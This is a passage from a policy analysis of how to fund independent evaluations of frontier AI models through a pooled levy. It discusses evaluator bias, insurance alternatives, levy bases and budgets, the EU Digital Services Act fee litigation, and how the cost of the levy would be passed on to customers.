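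Agencies paid by investors aren't reliably better either. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. These findings are compatible, because payment seems to push ratings up where a lot of money depends on them, but differences in competence between agencies can be larger than the effect of payment. Investors also have a stake in the ratings, since those who already hold a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it.

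In 2010 China added an independent agency alongside its existing ones. China Bond Rating combines investor payment with a public utility model. *Information asymmetry and credit rating* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that ratings became less inflated and more informative after it arrived. But the longer rise in ratings continued. *Blessing or Curse?* (2026) found that ratings from China's issuer-paid agencies rose by an average of 1.73 notches between 2006 and 2020, after allowing for changes in the companies' finances. Companies with looser ratings later had lower profits and a higher risk of default, so it is hard to argue that the agencies were merely better informed. By early 2025 more than 90 per cent of Chinese bond issuers had a rating of AA or above, according to Caixin's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025).

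A fund that paid only for occasional second opinions on AI evaluations might similarly make the developers' own evaluators more careful in the cases it covered but leave the rest of the market mostly unchanged.

### Where bias could survive

Critics can fairly object that pooling leaves some sources of bias in place. Someone still has to renew an evaluator's contract and give it access to the model, and someone might one day hire its staff. Some of these have much better remedies than others.

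#### Pleasing the fund

A fund administrator deciding whom to rehire might favour evaluators who avoid quarrels with developers. It might also favour alarming reports, because they justify a bigger budget.

Kalkar and colleagues would deal with this by keeping the findings from the administrator. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of work, and would pay no more for finding more failures. Qualified evaluators would get assignments by rotation or competitive bidding. The separate body that designates evaluators would review the quality of their work, and the results would affect future assignments. But that body would see the full findings, and the administrator would operate under it, so pressure could still reach evaluators through that body.

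Even so, this problem has the best remedies. Random assignment among qualified evaluators takes away most of the administrator's power to reward a convenient report, and the Gujarat trial used it successfully. Back-checks can catch both collusion with management and shirking, two failures that *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2019) distinguishes. A fund makes collusion less profitable, but it could make shirking worse, because an evaluator with a guaranteed fee earns nothing extra for a difficult investigation.

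#### Access to the model

Evaluators paid from a fund would still depend on developers for access, and even auditors with public money and official status can fail to get the data they need. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's Auditor General credible, complete and timely data, which impaired later audits.

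The remedy has to come from the law, through measures such as the access rights and binding arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues propose. They call Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague. Legal rights would help a lot, but an evaluator can't ask for a record it doesn't know exists. There is also no settled view of how much protection a developer's secrets need during an evaluation.

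#### A few large payers

A large contributor could threaten to leave a voluntary fund, but compulsory payment prevents this. Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto spending from it.

Kalkar and colleagues also draw on the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee chooses the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. A similar public contribution would give a fund some income that developers could not affect by disputing their bills.

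These measures protect this year's income, but a large payer can still lobby legislators to cut next year's levy or abolish the fund. That danger is greater in AI than in an industry with thousands of payers, because each frontier developer has a lot to gain from lobbying and can afford it.

#### Jobs and shares

An evaluator's staff may hope to work for a developer later, whoever pays their salaries now. The same problem has arisen in financial auditing, where staff at the American audit regulator leaked inspection plans to KPMG, which some of them had joined or hoped to join. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in frontier developers.

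Conflicts of interest from owning shares are easier to address. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody may assess a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. A fund could write both rules into its contracts and require disclosure.

At the salaries Thomas described, a cooling-off period that barred an evaluator's employee from joining a developer for one year could cost that employee several hundred thousand dollars. Some good candidates would avoid evaluation as a result, and they are already scarce. The better long-term remedy is probably a decent career outside the developers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the federal FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a field of its own and attract engineers to it. Steady levy income could also attract them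 by letting evaluators offer permanent jobs.

#### Shared beliefs

The hardest bias to remove is social and intellectual rather than financial. Many evaluators and developers' employees know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who warn of an ideological "monoculture". *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, written by a member of the AI safety community, describes that community as a "social cluster" and names METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as its most notable evaluators.

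Pooling could make this worse. When several developers each commission their own tests, their choices may be self-serving, but they are made separately. When one committee allocates all the money, a danger its members don't take seriously may get no testing.

The proposals differ in their priorities. A committee that shared Kalkar and colleagues' concern with everyday harms would move money from testing for biological weapons risks to testing tutoring and recruitment software, and one worried about extinction would move it back. Neither committee would be corrupt, and conflict-of-interest forms would not reveal this kind of bias.

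Some measures would limit the damage. Legislators could decide which risks deserve testing, so that evaluators don't choose their own priorities. The fund could keep a separate budget for new evaluators and methods. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest borrowing from forensic laboratories, where examiners sometimes receive disguised test cases among their ordinary work. But a disguised test catches only the mistakes its designers recognise, and the designers may come from the same small community as the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but for political and ideological conflicts, which have no known remedy yet, they suggest only further research.

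### Letting insurers pay

The best argument for compulsory liability insurance, the Institute for Law and AI's alternative to a pooled fund, is that an insurer loses money when an assessment is wrong and a fund administrator doesn't.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion. Its assessor puts the chance of a full claim at 0.1 per cent a year, when the true figure is 1 per cent. The insurer expects to pay out an average of $1 million a year, but the true average is $10 million. It has a strong reason to find a better assessor, and an assessor who wants to keep the insurer's business has a reason to be accurate. Under a fund, someone has to design back-checks and reviews to create the same incentive.

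Some history supports this. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick buildings and spread fire-prevention practices. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) also notes that cyber insurers assess clients' security extensively before agreeing to cover them.

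But insurance also makes the insured company less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their monitoring and other safety efforts outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks they could do so for catastrophic AI risks, but only with government intervention. The law would have to require cover specifically for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. It would also have to forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer of its own.

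One reason to prefer a single insurer is that competing insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business. An insurer that wants a developer's premium has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor that wants its fee. A mutual would remove the competition but put the developers in charge of the body that paid their assessors. They would have a reason to police one another, since each would share the cost of the others' accidents, but they would also share an interest in keeping premiums and safety requirements low.

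Experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. Another LawAI post says insurers' efforts largely failed to reduce their clients' exposure to cyber risk, and predicts that insurers will have trouble modelling AI risks too. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the main problem to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their clients are running or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The CSIS paper says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents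 and chatbots.

An insurer's losses are also limited. With $1 billion of cover, it would pay the same for a disaster that did $100 billion of damage as for one that did $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger one. Trout (2024) proposes that the government take the insurer's place by requiring developers of models above a certain size to join a programme that charges them according to their risk and bears the losses itself. A fund built this way would lose money when its assessments were wrong. Trout accepts that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so this financial incentive fails for the worst risks.

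A legislature can use both insurers and a fund. Kalkar and colleagues propose passing relevant findings from a fund's evaluations to insurers, which would supply some of the information that CSIS says they lack. Insurers' prices could also be a check on the fund. If a developer received a favourable report but insurers still charged it an unusually high premium, the fund's administrator would have a good reason to order a second test.

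## Setting the size of the levy and what it is charged on

A legislature that wants a pooled fund should first estimate the cost of testing, then choose a rate that covers it. If it instead fixed a rate and spent whatever the levy brought in, the fund's income would rise and fall with the fortunes of the AI industry, even if the number of models to test stayed the same.

### A budget of $100 million

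The illustrative budget below assumes that frontier developers together make 24 major releases a year and that evaluating each one costs $3 million.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 24 releases at $3 million | $72 million |
| Reserve for repeat tests | 6 full evaluations at $3 million | $18 million |
| Administration | Lump sum | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$100 million** |

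The $3 million is the least certain figure here, because few costs have been published. The $400,000 of credits that METR used in its inquiry into OpenAI's agents covered computing but not salaries, and METR took no payment from OpenAI from which its staff costs could be estimated (METR, 2026). The inquiry also dealt with one incident over less than three weeks, which is a different job from assessing a new model for every serious danger.

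If a full evaluation used the same amount of computing, $2.6 million would be left for staff. At the $1 million a year that Thomas gives for a good AI engineer, this would pay ten people for about three months. That seems reasonable for thorough tests and an audit of the company's safety practices, but far too much for rerunning a standard hacking test.

The total depends heavily on this guess about the cost of each evaluation. If an evaluation cost $1 million and the reserve still covered six repeats, the fund would need $40 million a year. At $6 million per evaluation, it would need $190 million. The number of releases is also uncertain, since a legislature could count only new models or include every substantial update. It would be sensible to treat the first year's budget as provisional and require evaluators to report what they actually spend.

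Kalkar and colleagues would divide a fund into five accounts: evaluations, a protected reserve, grants for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The illustrative budget has no money for grants, and its $10 million for administration would also have to cover public reporting, security and appeals.

### Six things to charge

The rate is the budget divided by the size of the levy base, such as total revenue. The base sizes in this table are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

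| Levy base | Assumed size | Charge that raises $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Developers' capital spending | $200 billion | 0.05% |
| Sales of computing power | $250 billion | 0.04% |
| Training computation | 10^28 operations | $1 million per 10^26 operations |
| Flat fee | 10 developers | $10 million each |
| Fee per model | 24 releases | About $4.2 million each |

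All six options raise the same sum but divide it very differently among developers. An established developer with $60 billion in revenue and two releases a year would pay $60 million under a revenue levy, but about $8 million under a fee per model. A start-up with $1 billion in revenue and four releases a year would pay $1 million under the revenue levy and about $17 million under the fee per model.

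| Levy base | Stability | Ease of measurement | Ease of avoidance | Fit with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fairly steady | Easy for a whole company, harder for its AI business | Moderate: book AI sales under another product | Weak |
| Capital spending | Uneven | Similar to revenue | Easy: rent computers instead of buying them | Moderate |
| Training computation | Uneven, because a few large projects dominate | Hard: the developer holds the records | Moderate: use methods that the law doesn't count | Moderate, and likely to weaken |
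| Computing sales | Fairly steady | Easy where there are invoices | Moderate: use private or foreign data centres | Weak |
| Flat fee | Very steady | Very easy | Hard once the law covers a firm | None |
| Fee per model | Varies with releases | Easy once the law defines a model | Moderate: combine several models in one release | Good for workload, weaker for danger |

An advantage of charging the levy on revenue is that large companies already report it in audited accounts, but deciding which revenue counts is difficult. Google puts AI into products that earn money from advertising, so someone would have to decide how much of that income comes from AI. A levy on the whole company's revenue would avoid that decision but would charge Google heavily for business unrelated to frontier models. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a developer may have no sales from a very capable model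 that it uses only internally.

Training computation looks like a better measure of danger, and developers have to count it anyway because American laws use 10^26 operations to decide who is a frontier developer. But Thomas accepts that it measures the scale of training, not what the model can do. If researchers trained an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a charge on computation would fall by 90 per cent and the danger would stay the same. Computation is more useful for deciding which firms to cover than how much each should pay.

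A fee per model follows the evaluators' workload most closely. The EU has a loose precedent in finance, where some firms use standard models to calculate how much collateral they must exchange. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing EMIR* (2026) describes new rules on the fees the European Banking Authority may charge for validating those models. But an AI developer facing a $4.2 million fee for each release could sell three models as three settings of a single product to reduce its fees, whereas financial firms have little reason to disguise one model as another.

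A levy can also combine a flat minimum with a charge on revenue. A minimum of $1 million from each of ten developers would cover the $10 million for administration, and a charge of 0.09 per cent on $100 billion in revenue would raise the other $90 million. A company with a powerful model and no sales would still pay the minimum. This combination is probably the best choice for a first levy, because it relies mostly on figures that auditors already check and takes account of what each company can afford.

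### The charges proposed for AI

Only Koivula and Tlaie suggest a rate, 0.05 per cent of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the top companies, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They note that this is similar to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

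Their calculation seems to apply the rate to all of each company's capital spending, although the proposal covers only spending on general-purpose AI. If half of a company's $100 billion in capital spending went into general-purpose AI, it would owe $25 million instead of $50 million. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might owe very little, because rent is generally an operating cost and not a capital one.

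The dollar amounts also go out of date as spending changes, since every extra $20 billion a company spends adds $10 million to its contribution. A single company spending $200 billion a year would owe $100 million, enough for the entire illustrative budget. Four companies spending that much would together owe $400 million, and a legislature that needed only $100 million could cut the rate to 0.0125 per cent. The fund would grow automatically with AI development, which Koivula and Tlaie saw as an advantage, but it is one only if the cost of testing grows at a similar pace.

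Thomas wants the statute to set a floor and a ceiling for his charge on computing providers, each as a percentage of spending on computing, so that nobody can underfund the regulator or let its budget grow without limit. He gives no percentages. With a floor of 0.02 per cent and a ceiling of 0.08 per cent, for example, annual spending of $250 billion would allow a budget of $50 million to $200 million.

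Limits set as percentages would rise with spending on computing even if there was no more testing to do. If that spending doubled to $500 billion, the floor would rise to $100 million. A floor in dollars that rose with evaluators' costs would protect the budget without this problem. Thomas's charge would also need a rule for companies that run their own data centres, because a charge on sales alone would miss all the computing that a company such as Google uses itself.

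Kalkar and colleagues come closest to charging companies for the work of testing their models. Their "evaluation fee" would put companies into bands by expected workload, taking account of the access evaluators need. They don't say how many bands there should be or what companies in each should pay. For example, if four developers paid $16 million each, four paid $8 million each and two paid $2 million each, the fee would raise $100 million.

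Bands save the administrator from arguing over small differences, but they give developers near a boundary more reason to dispute their band. In the illustration, moving up from the middle band would cost a developer $8 million a year, so the developer would have a reason to describe a major change to a model as a minor one. The administrator could create a useful incentive to cooperate by counting slow or awkward access as extra work, because a developer that made evaluation difficult could then end up in a higher band.

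### Europe's fee on very large online platforms

The EU already sets the size of one levy on technology companies by starting with a budget. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists an annual fee among these services' duties, along with risk assessments and independent audits. The fee pays for the Commission's supervision but not for the auditors.

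The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains the calculation.

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year, including staff, outside experts and software.
2. It divides the cost among the services according to how many monthly users each has in the EU and how many days of the year the law covers it.
3. It caps each company's total at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the whole group's profit counts.
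4. It moves any amount above one company's cap to the companies still below theirs, and repeats this until it has allocated the full cost.

Apart from some rounding, a service's fee before the cap is the total cost × (its users × its days) ÷ (the sum of users × days for all services). The cap is the same percentage that Koivula and Tlaie suggested, but it applies to profit, which is usually much smaller than a large AI company's capital spending.

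A company that makes a loss pays nothing, because its cap is zero. The next table shows how this would work with three invented companies and a total cost of €50 million.

| Company | Share of users | Fee before cap | Worldwide profit | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €25 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €40 million |
| B | 30% | €15 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €10 million |
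| C | 20% | €10 million | None | €0 | €0 |

Company A has half the users but pays 80 per cent of the cost. The technology trade association CCIA (2023) objected to this while the rule was still a draft, arguing that services should not have to cover the amounts above other services' caps. The objection has merit, but if those amounts were not passed on to other services, either taxpayers would have to cover the €15 million or the Commission would have to do less.

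Copying the profit cap would be a mistake for frontier AI. A developer can spend everything it earns on training its next model and report no profit for years, so it would pay nothing towards testing some of the most capable models. With a cap of 0.05 per cent of profit, developers would also need combined profits of at least $200 billion for the fund to raise $100 million. A cap set as a percentage of revenue would still protect small companies, and developers would find it much harder to reduce to zero.

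#### The Meta and TikTok rulings

The fee's legal problems came from how the Commission counted users. When it set the first fees in November 2023, it found that companies counted their users in different ways and that some treated their methods as confidential. It therefore estimated the number of users of every service itself, using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached its method to the individual decisions setting each company's fee.

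Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use one method for all services and rely on outside data. A common method made sense because each service's share of the cost depends on its number of users relative to the others.

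The Commission put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of document. The Act required it to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act, which is a general rule. The Commission must consult experts from the member states on such an act, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it. The judges considered the user count an essential part of the fee calculation, so the method for counting users belonged in the delegated act too. The Commission argued that it might have to update a detailed method every year, but this did not persuade the judges.

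The companies still had to pay, because the General Court kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission replaced them, for at most 12 months after the judgment became final. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay the fee, and worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without money for supervision. It did not decide TikTok's other complaints, such as its claim that the user estimates discriminated between platforms.

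The Commission was already planning to revise the rule before it lost in court. In May, Newman (2025) reported in *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* that the Commission would propose a change by the end of June. It appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The TikTok ruling is also under appeal, and the 12 months cannot start until the judgments are final.

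Eleven cases over fees for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were pending at the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Some of the newer cases go beyond procedure, with companies including Google and Amazon arguing that the use of group-wide profits and how users are measured break EU law, as MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported. If they win on group profits, the Commission may have to recalculate the caps and shift costs between companies.

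Companies have gone to court over the fees, although the sums are small for businesses of their size. Euronews (2025) put the total charged in 2024 at €58.2 million, and Meta estimated its share at €11 million (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025). Despite the litigation, every company paid its 2025 fee on time, and the European Commission collected €54.8 million.

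An AI levy would be open to similar challenges, because "AI revenue" and "training computation" are at least as hard to define as a monthly user. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring the administrator to publish its measurement method as a formal rule before charging anyone. It could also require developers to report the figures in a standard form, so the administrator would not have to rely on outside estimates. Payers could still sue, but they would find it harder to argue that the administrator had made up the method as it went along.

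#### ChatGPT joins the list

The European fee will soon apply to a frontier developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox. This brought the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. The fee rules count a service from the year its designation takes effect, so OpenAI's first fee should also come in 2027.

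Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put ChatGPT's search users in the EU at 159.1 million and noted that these are only part of its audience there. Basing a fee on user numbers makes sense for a social network, where harmful content does more damage when more people see it. But user numbers are a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a model can break into computer networks, because that work is the same whether the model has a hundred million users or none. The DSA fee is also capped according to the provider's profit in the previous year, so OpenAI will pay nothing if its accounts for that year show a loss.

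### Thresholds

The simplest threshold exempts small firms and charges larger ones on all their revenue. If the levy were 0.1 per cent and the threshold were $500 million in revenue, the figure Illinois uses for its audits, a developer with $499 million would pay nothing and one with $501 million would pay $501,000. A legislature can remove this jump by charging only the revenue above $500 million. A company with $600 million would then pay $100,000. If ten developers each had $500 million exempt, the taxable base in the illustration would shrink from $100 billion to $95 billion, and the rate would have to rise to about 0.105 per cent to raise the same amount.

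A revenue threshold would leave out a start-up that had trained a frontier model before selling anything. Thomas would cover any organisation with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, so that start-ups would have a say in the regulator he proposes. He thinks the costs of taking part are trivial compared with the cost of that much computing. Every organisation that meets the same threshold could owe the $1 million minimum fee, with any higher charge based on revenue.

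Any threshold set in computation will need revising. Thomas would have the government supervisor revise it, because established companies have an incentive to set it in their own favour. He expects a test of capability to replace the computation threshold eventually. He would also let the supervisor designate individual companies that had plainly organised themselves to stay below the threshold. That power would be useful for a levy too, though companies would probably appeal each time it was used.

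### Adjusting the rate and dealing with surpluses

If the budget comes first, the administrator has to recalculate the rate every year.

**Rate = (next year's budget − surplus carried forward + any deficit) ÷ expected size of the base**

Suppose the fund in the illustration spent all of its first year's budget except the $18 million reserve. If the second year's budget were the same, the fund would need to raise only $82 million. If developers' revenue had meanwhile grown from $100 billion to $160 billion, the rate would fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.051 per cent.

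If a slump halved revenue to $50 billion while the reserve was empty, the rate would have to double to 0.2 per cent to raise the usual $100 million, just when developers could least afford it. A statutory ceiling of 0.15 per cent would limit the levy to $75 million, but a full reserve would bring the money available to $93 million, nearly enough for a normal year. A ceiling on the rate therefore needs a reserve, which the administrator has to build up in good years.

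Surpluses are likely at first because new organisations tend to hire more slowly than they plan. The European Commission expected its supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it recruited 80 people later than planned. It will subtract the €15.7 million difference from its estimate for 2027. Companies that overpaid in 2024 will therefore get the benefit in their 2026 bills, in proportion to what they owe by then. A company that has shrunk since 2024 will get back less than it overpaid.

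A fund for AI testing would have to be more careful about returning money, because a surplus might mean that evaluations had not happened. If a developer delayed access until it was too late to test a model that year, refunding the unspent $3 million would reward the delay. The money should stay in the fund to pay for the late evaluation. Any other surplus could first refill the reserve and then reduce everyone's next bill.

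Kalkar and colleagues want the rules on refilling the reserve, unused balances, refunds and insolvency settled before the fund starts. Advance payment would help with insolvency. If a developer goes bankrupt in June, the fund will already have the developer's payment for the year, and evaluators can finish testing any models still in use.

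## Estimating who bears the cost and how the market responds

A company that pays a levy can often recover part of it by charging its customers more. The levy's incidence is how the burden is finally divided. For frontier AI, the burden could fall on users, developers' shareholders, companies that rent out computing power, or start-ups that never enter the market because of the levy.

### How a charge reaches customers

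RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, gives the example of a product that sells for £10 when its makers' costs rise by £1 a unit. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, the price rises to £11 and they bear the whole increase in cost. If they would all stop buying at the slightest price rise, the price stays at £10 and the makers bear it. Most markets fall in between, and the share of the cost increase that is added to the price is called pass-through.

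When there are many small sellers, pass-through depends on the elasticities of supply and demand, which are the percentages by which the quantities supplied and demanded change when the price changes by 1 per cent.

**Pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)**

"Absolute" means ignoring the minus sign, which demand elasticity has because demand falls as prices rise. If the demand elasticity is 1, customers bear 80 per cent of the charge when the supply elasticity is 4, and 20 per cent when it is 0.25. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) explains that the split is the same whether the law bills sellers or buyers. If buyers were billed, sellers' prices would fall until each side bore the same share as if sellers had been billed.

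Companies that rent out computing power would probably bear most of a new charge at first, because they can't quickly add or remove data centres. Over several years they could build fewer data centres, which would shift more of the charge to customers.

Frontier AI has only a few large sellers, so the Cournot model of competition fits it better. In this model, each firm decides how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the market price. If *n* firms have the same constant cost per unit and demand follows a straight line, they pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of a charge that they all face. A monopolist passes on 50 per cent, and five firms pass on about 83 per cent.

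Suppose five firms each have costs of $40 a unit, and the market price is $100 minus the number of units sold. Together they sell 50 units at $50 each. A levy of $6 a unit raises the price to $55 and cuts sales to 45 units. The fund receives $270. Customers are $237.50 worse off, counting the purchases they give up, and the firms' combined profit falls by $95. The losses add up to more than the fund receives because the firms were already restricting sales to keep the price up, and the levy makes them sell even less.

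If only one of the five firms paid the $6, the price would rise by $1. RBB Economics point out that in this model a single firm's pass-through is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms. A developer whose contribution to a voluntary fund rose with its sales would therefore have to absorb most of it while its rivals paid nothing, a disadvantage that a compulsory levy removes.

Five-sixths is not a reliable forecast for AI. Pass-through also depends on how quickly customers leave as prices keep rising, which RBB Economics call extremely difficult to measure. In some markets, pass-through exceeds 100 per cent. The usual view that competition increases pass-through assumes that each extra unit costs the same to produce. *Does competition increase pass-through?* finds the opposite effect when each extra unit costs even modestly more than the last.

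### Charges on computing and fixed fees

A charge on the computing that runs a model raises the cost of producing each extra answer, which gives the developer a reason to raise its price. A fixed yearly fee doesn't change that cost. In the example above, the most profitable price for the five firms would still be $50 if each also owed a $30 fee.

A fixed fee affects prices mainly by changing the number of firms. Each of the five firms earns $100 before overheads. If one has overheads of $80, the $30 fee turns its profit into a loss and it leaves the market. The price then rises to $52, and each remaining firm earns $144 before the fee and $114 after it, compared with $100 when there was no fee.

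Real companies don't always set prices this way. RBB Economics cites a survey of 600 American manufacturers in which 69.5 per cent based prices on their full costs, including fixed ones. Some of a fixed fee might therefore be passed on to customers even if no firm left the market.

A charge on training computation is closer to a fixed fee than to a charge on use. The developer owes it once, before selling anything, and it doesn't change the cost of answering a customer's question. The charge would discourage large training runs more than it would raise prices.

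Computing providers would pass part of Thomas's proposed charge on to developers, who would pass part of that on to AI users, so the two pass-through rates multiply. With five equal computing providers and five equal developers, users would bear 5/6 × 5/6, or about 69 per cent, of the charge. The providers and developers would share the rest.

### What a $100 million fund would cost each company

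The two largest independent developers now have combined annualized revenue above the $100 billion assumed for the illustrative 0.1 per cent levy. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). A $100 million fund would cost them about 0.08 per cent of that revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put their combined rate at $30 billion at the start of the year, when the same fund would have cost 0.33 per cent.

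These figures project recent sales over a whole year, and they can be badly wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier estimates of OpenAI's revenue. With a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue, a $20 billion error would change OpenAI's bill by $20 million, so the levy should use audited revenue from a completed year.

Users would hardly notice a 0.1 per cent charge. If developers passed on all of it, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by two cents. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available estimate of how businesses respond to AI prices, based on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to many models. When one provider of a model raised its price by 1 per cent relative to others offering the same model, its sales fell by about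 1.1 per cent. Demand for AI as a whole responds less, because customers can't avoid an industry-wide increase by switching provider. A 0.1 per cent rise would probably reduce use by less than 0.11 per cent.

If the $100 million were divided equally among six developers, each would owe about $16.7 million regardless of revenue, so small companies would owe very different amounts than under the 0.1 per cent charge. The table compares the equal split with that charge and with the combination suggested for a first levy, a $1 million minimum plus 0.09 per cent of revenue.

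| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal split among six | 0.1% of revenue | $1 million plus 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $16.7 million (0.03%) | $50 million (0.1%) | $46 million (0.09%) |
| $1 billion | $16.7 million (1.7%) | $1 million (0.1%) | $1.9 million (0.19%) |
| $50 million | $16.7 million (33%) | $50,000 (0.1%) | $1.05 million (2.1%) |

For the smallest developer in the table, $16.7 million would be a third of revenue, but companies training frontier models get most of their money from investors. If that developer had raised $2 billion, $16.7 million would be less than 1 per cent of the amount raised. The same sum would also pay about 16 engineers for a year at Thomas's figure of $1 million each, and losing them would hurt a company that size far more than it would hurt OpenAI.

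### Small companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a useful precedent for compliance costs that burden small firms more than large ones. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It required managers of listed companies to assess their own financial controls and auditors to check those assessments, though small companies later got a permanent exemption from the auditor's check.

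Fox News reported early findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The smallest listed companies, worth $75 million or less, paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. In a separate report, researchers at RAND said the higher costs had led more small companies to return to private ownership.

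More recent figures are less dramatic. In GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a company's audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year it lost the exemption, and then mostly levelled off. The sample had only 98 companies, and GAO warns against generalising from it. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to double to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000. Large companies still spend less on compliance relative to their size. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

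These costs resemble the cost of an AI evaluation, which takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one. At the illustrative $3 million per evaluation, a start-up with two releases a year would pay $6 million under the auditee-pays model, in which it hires its own evaluator. Under the 0.1 per cent levy, the start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay $50,000 and the fund would cover the rest. A pooled fund can therefore cost small developers less than the audit laws that American states are now passing.

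The fund would not cover the start-up's own staff time. If five engineers spent two months preparing access and answering evaluators' questions, their time would cost the start-up more than $800,000, far more than the levy. GAO notes that cost data on Sarbanes-Oxley may miss such staff time. A fund could pay small developers a fixed allowance for it.

The exemption for small companies also had drawbacks. According to GAO, some exempt companies put the savings into research, but others found it more expensive to raise money because investors had less reliable information about them. Young companies with the exemption also had to correct serious accounting errors more often, at a rate of 4 per cent a year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7 per cent for mid-sized companies without it. Their youth may explain some of the difference. To spare these companies the cost of the auditor's check,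 Congress had to give up the check itself, but an AI fund could exempt a start-up from paying and still test its models.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Other companies often host the model and sell access, and the developer may earn nothing from them. In that case, a levy on developers' revenue would raise little from the model even if it were widely used.

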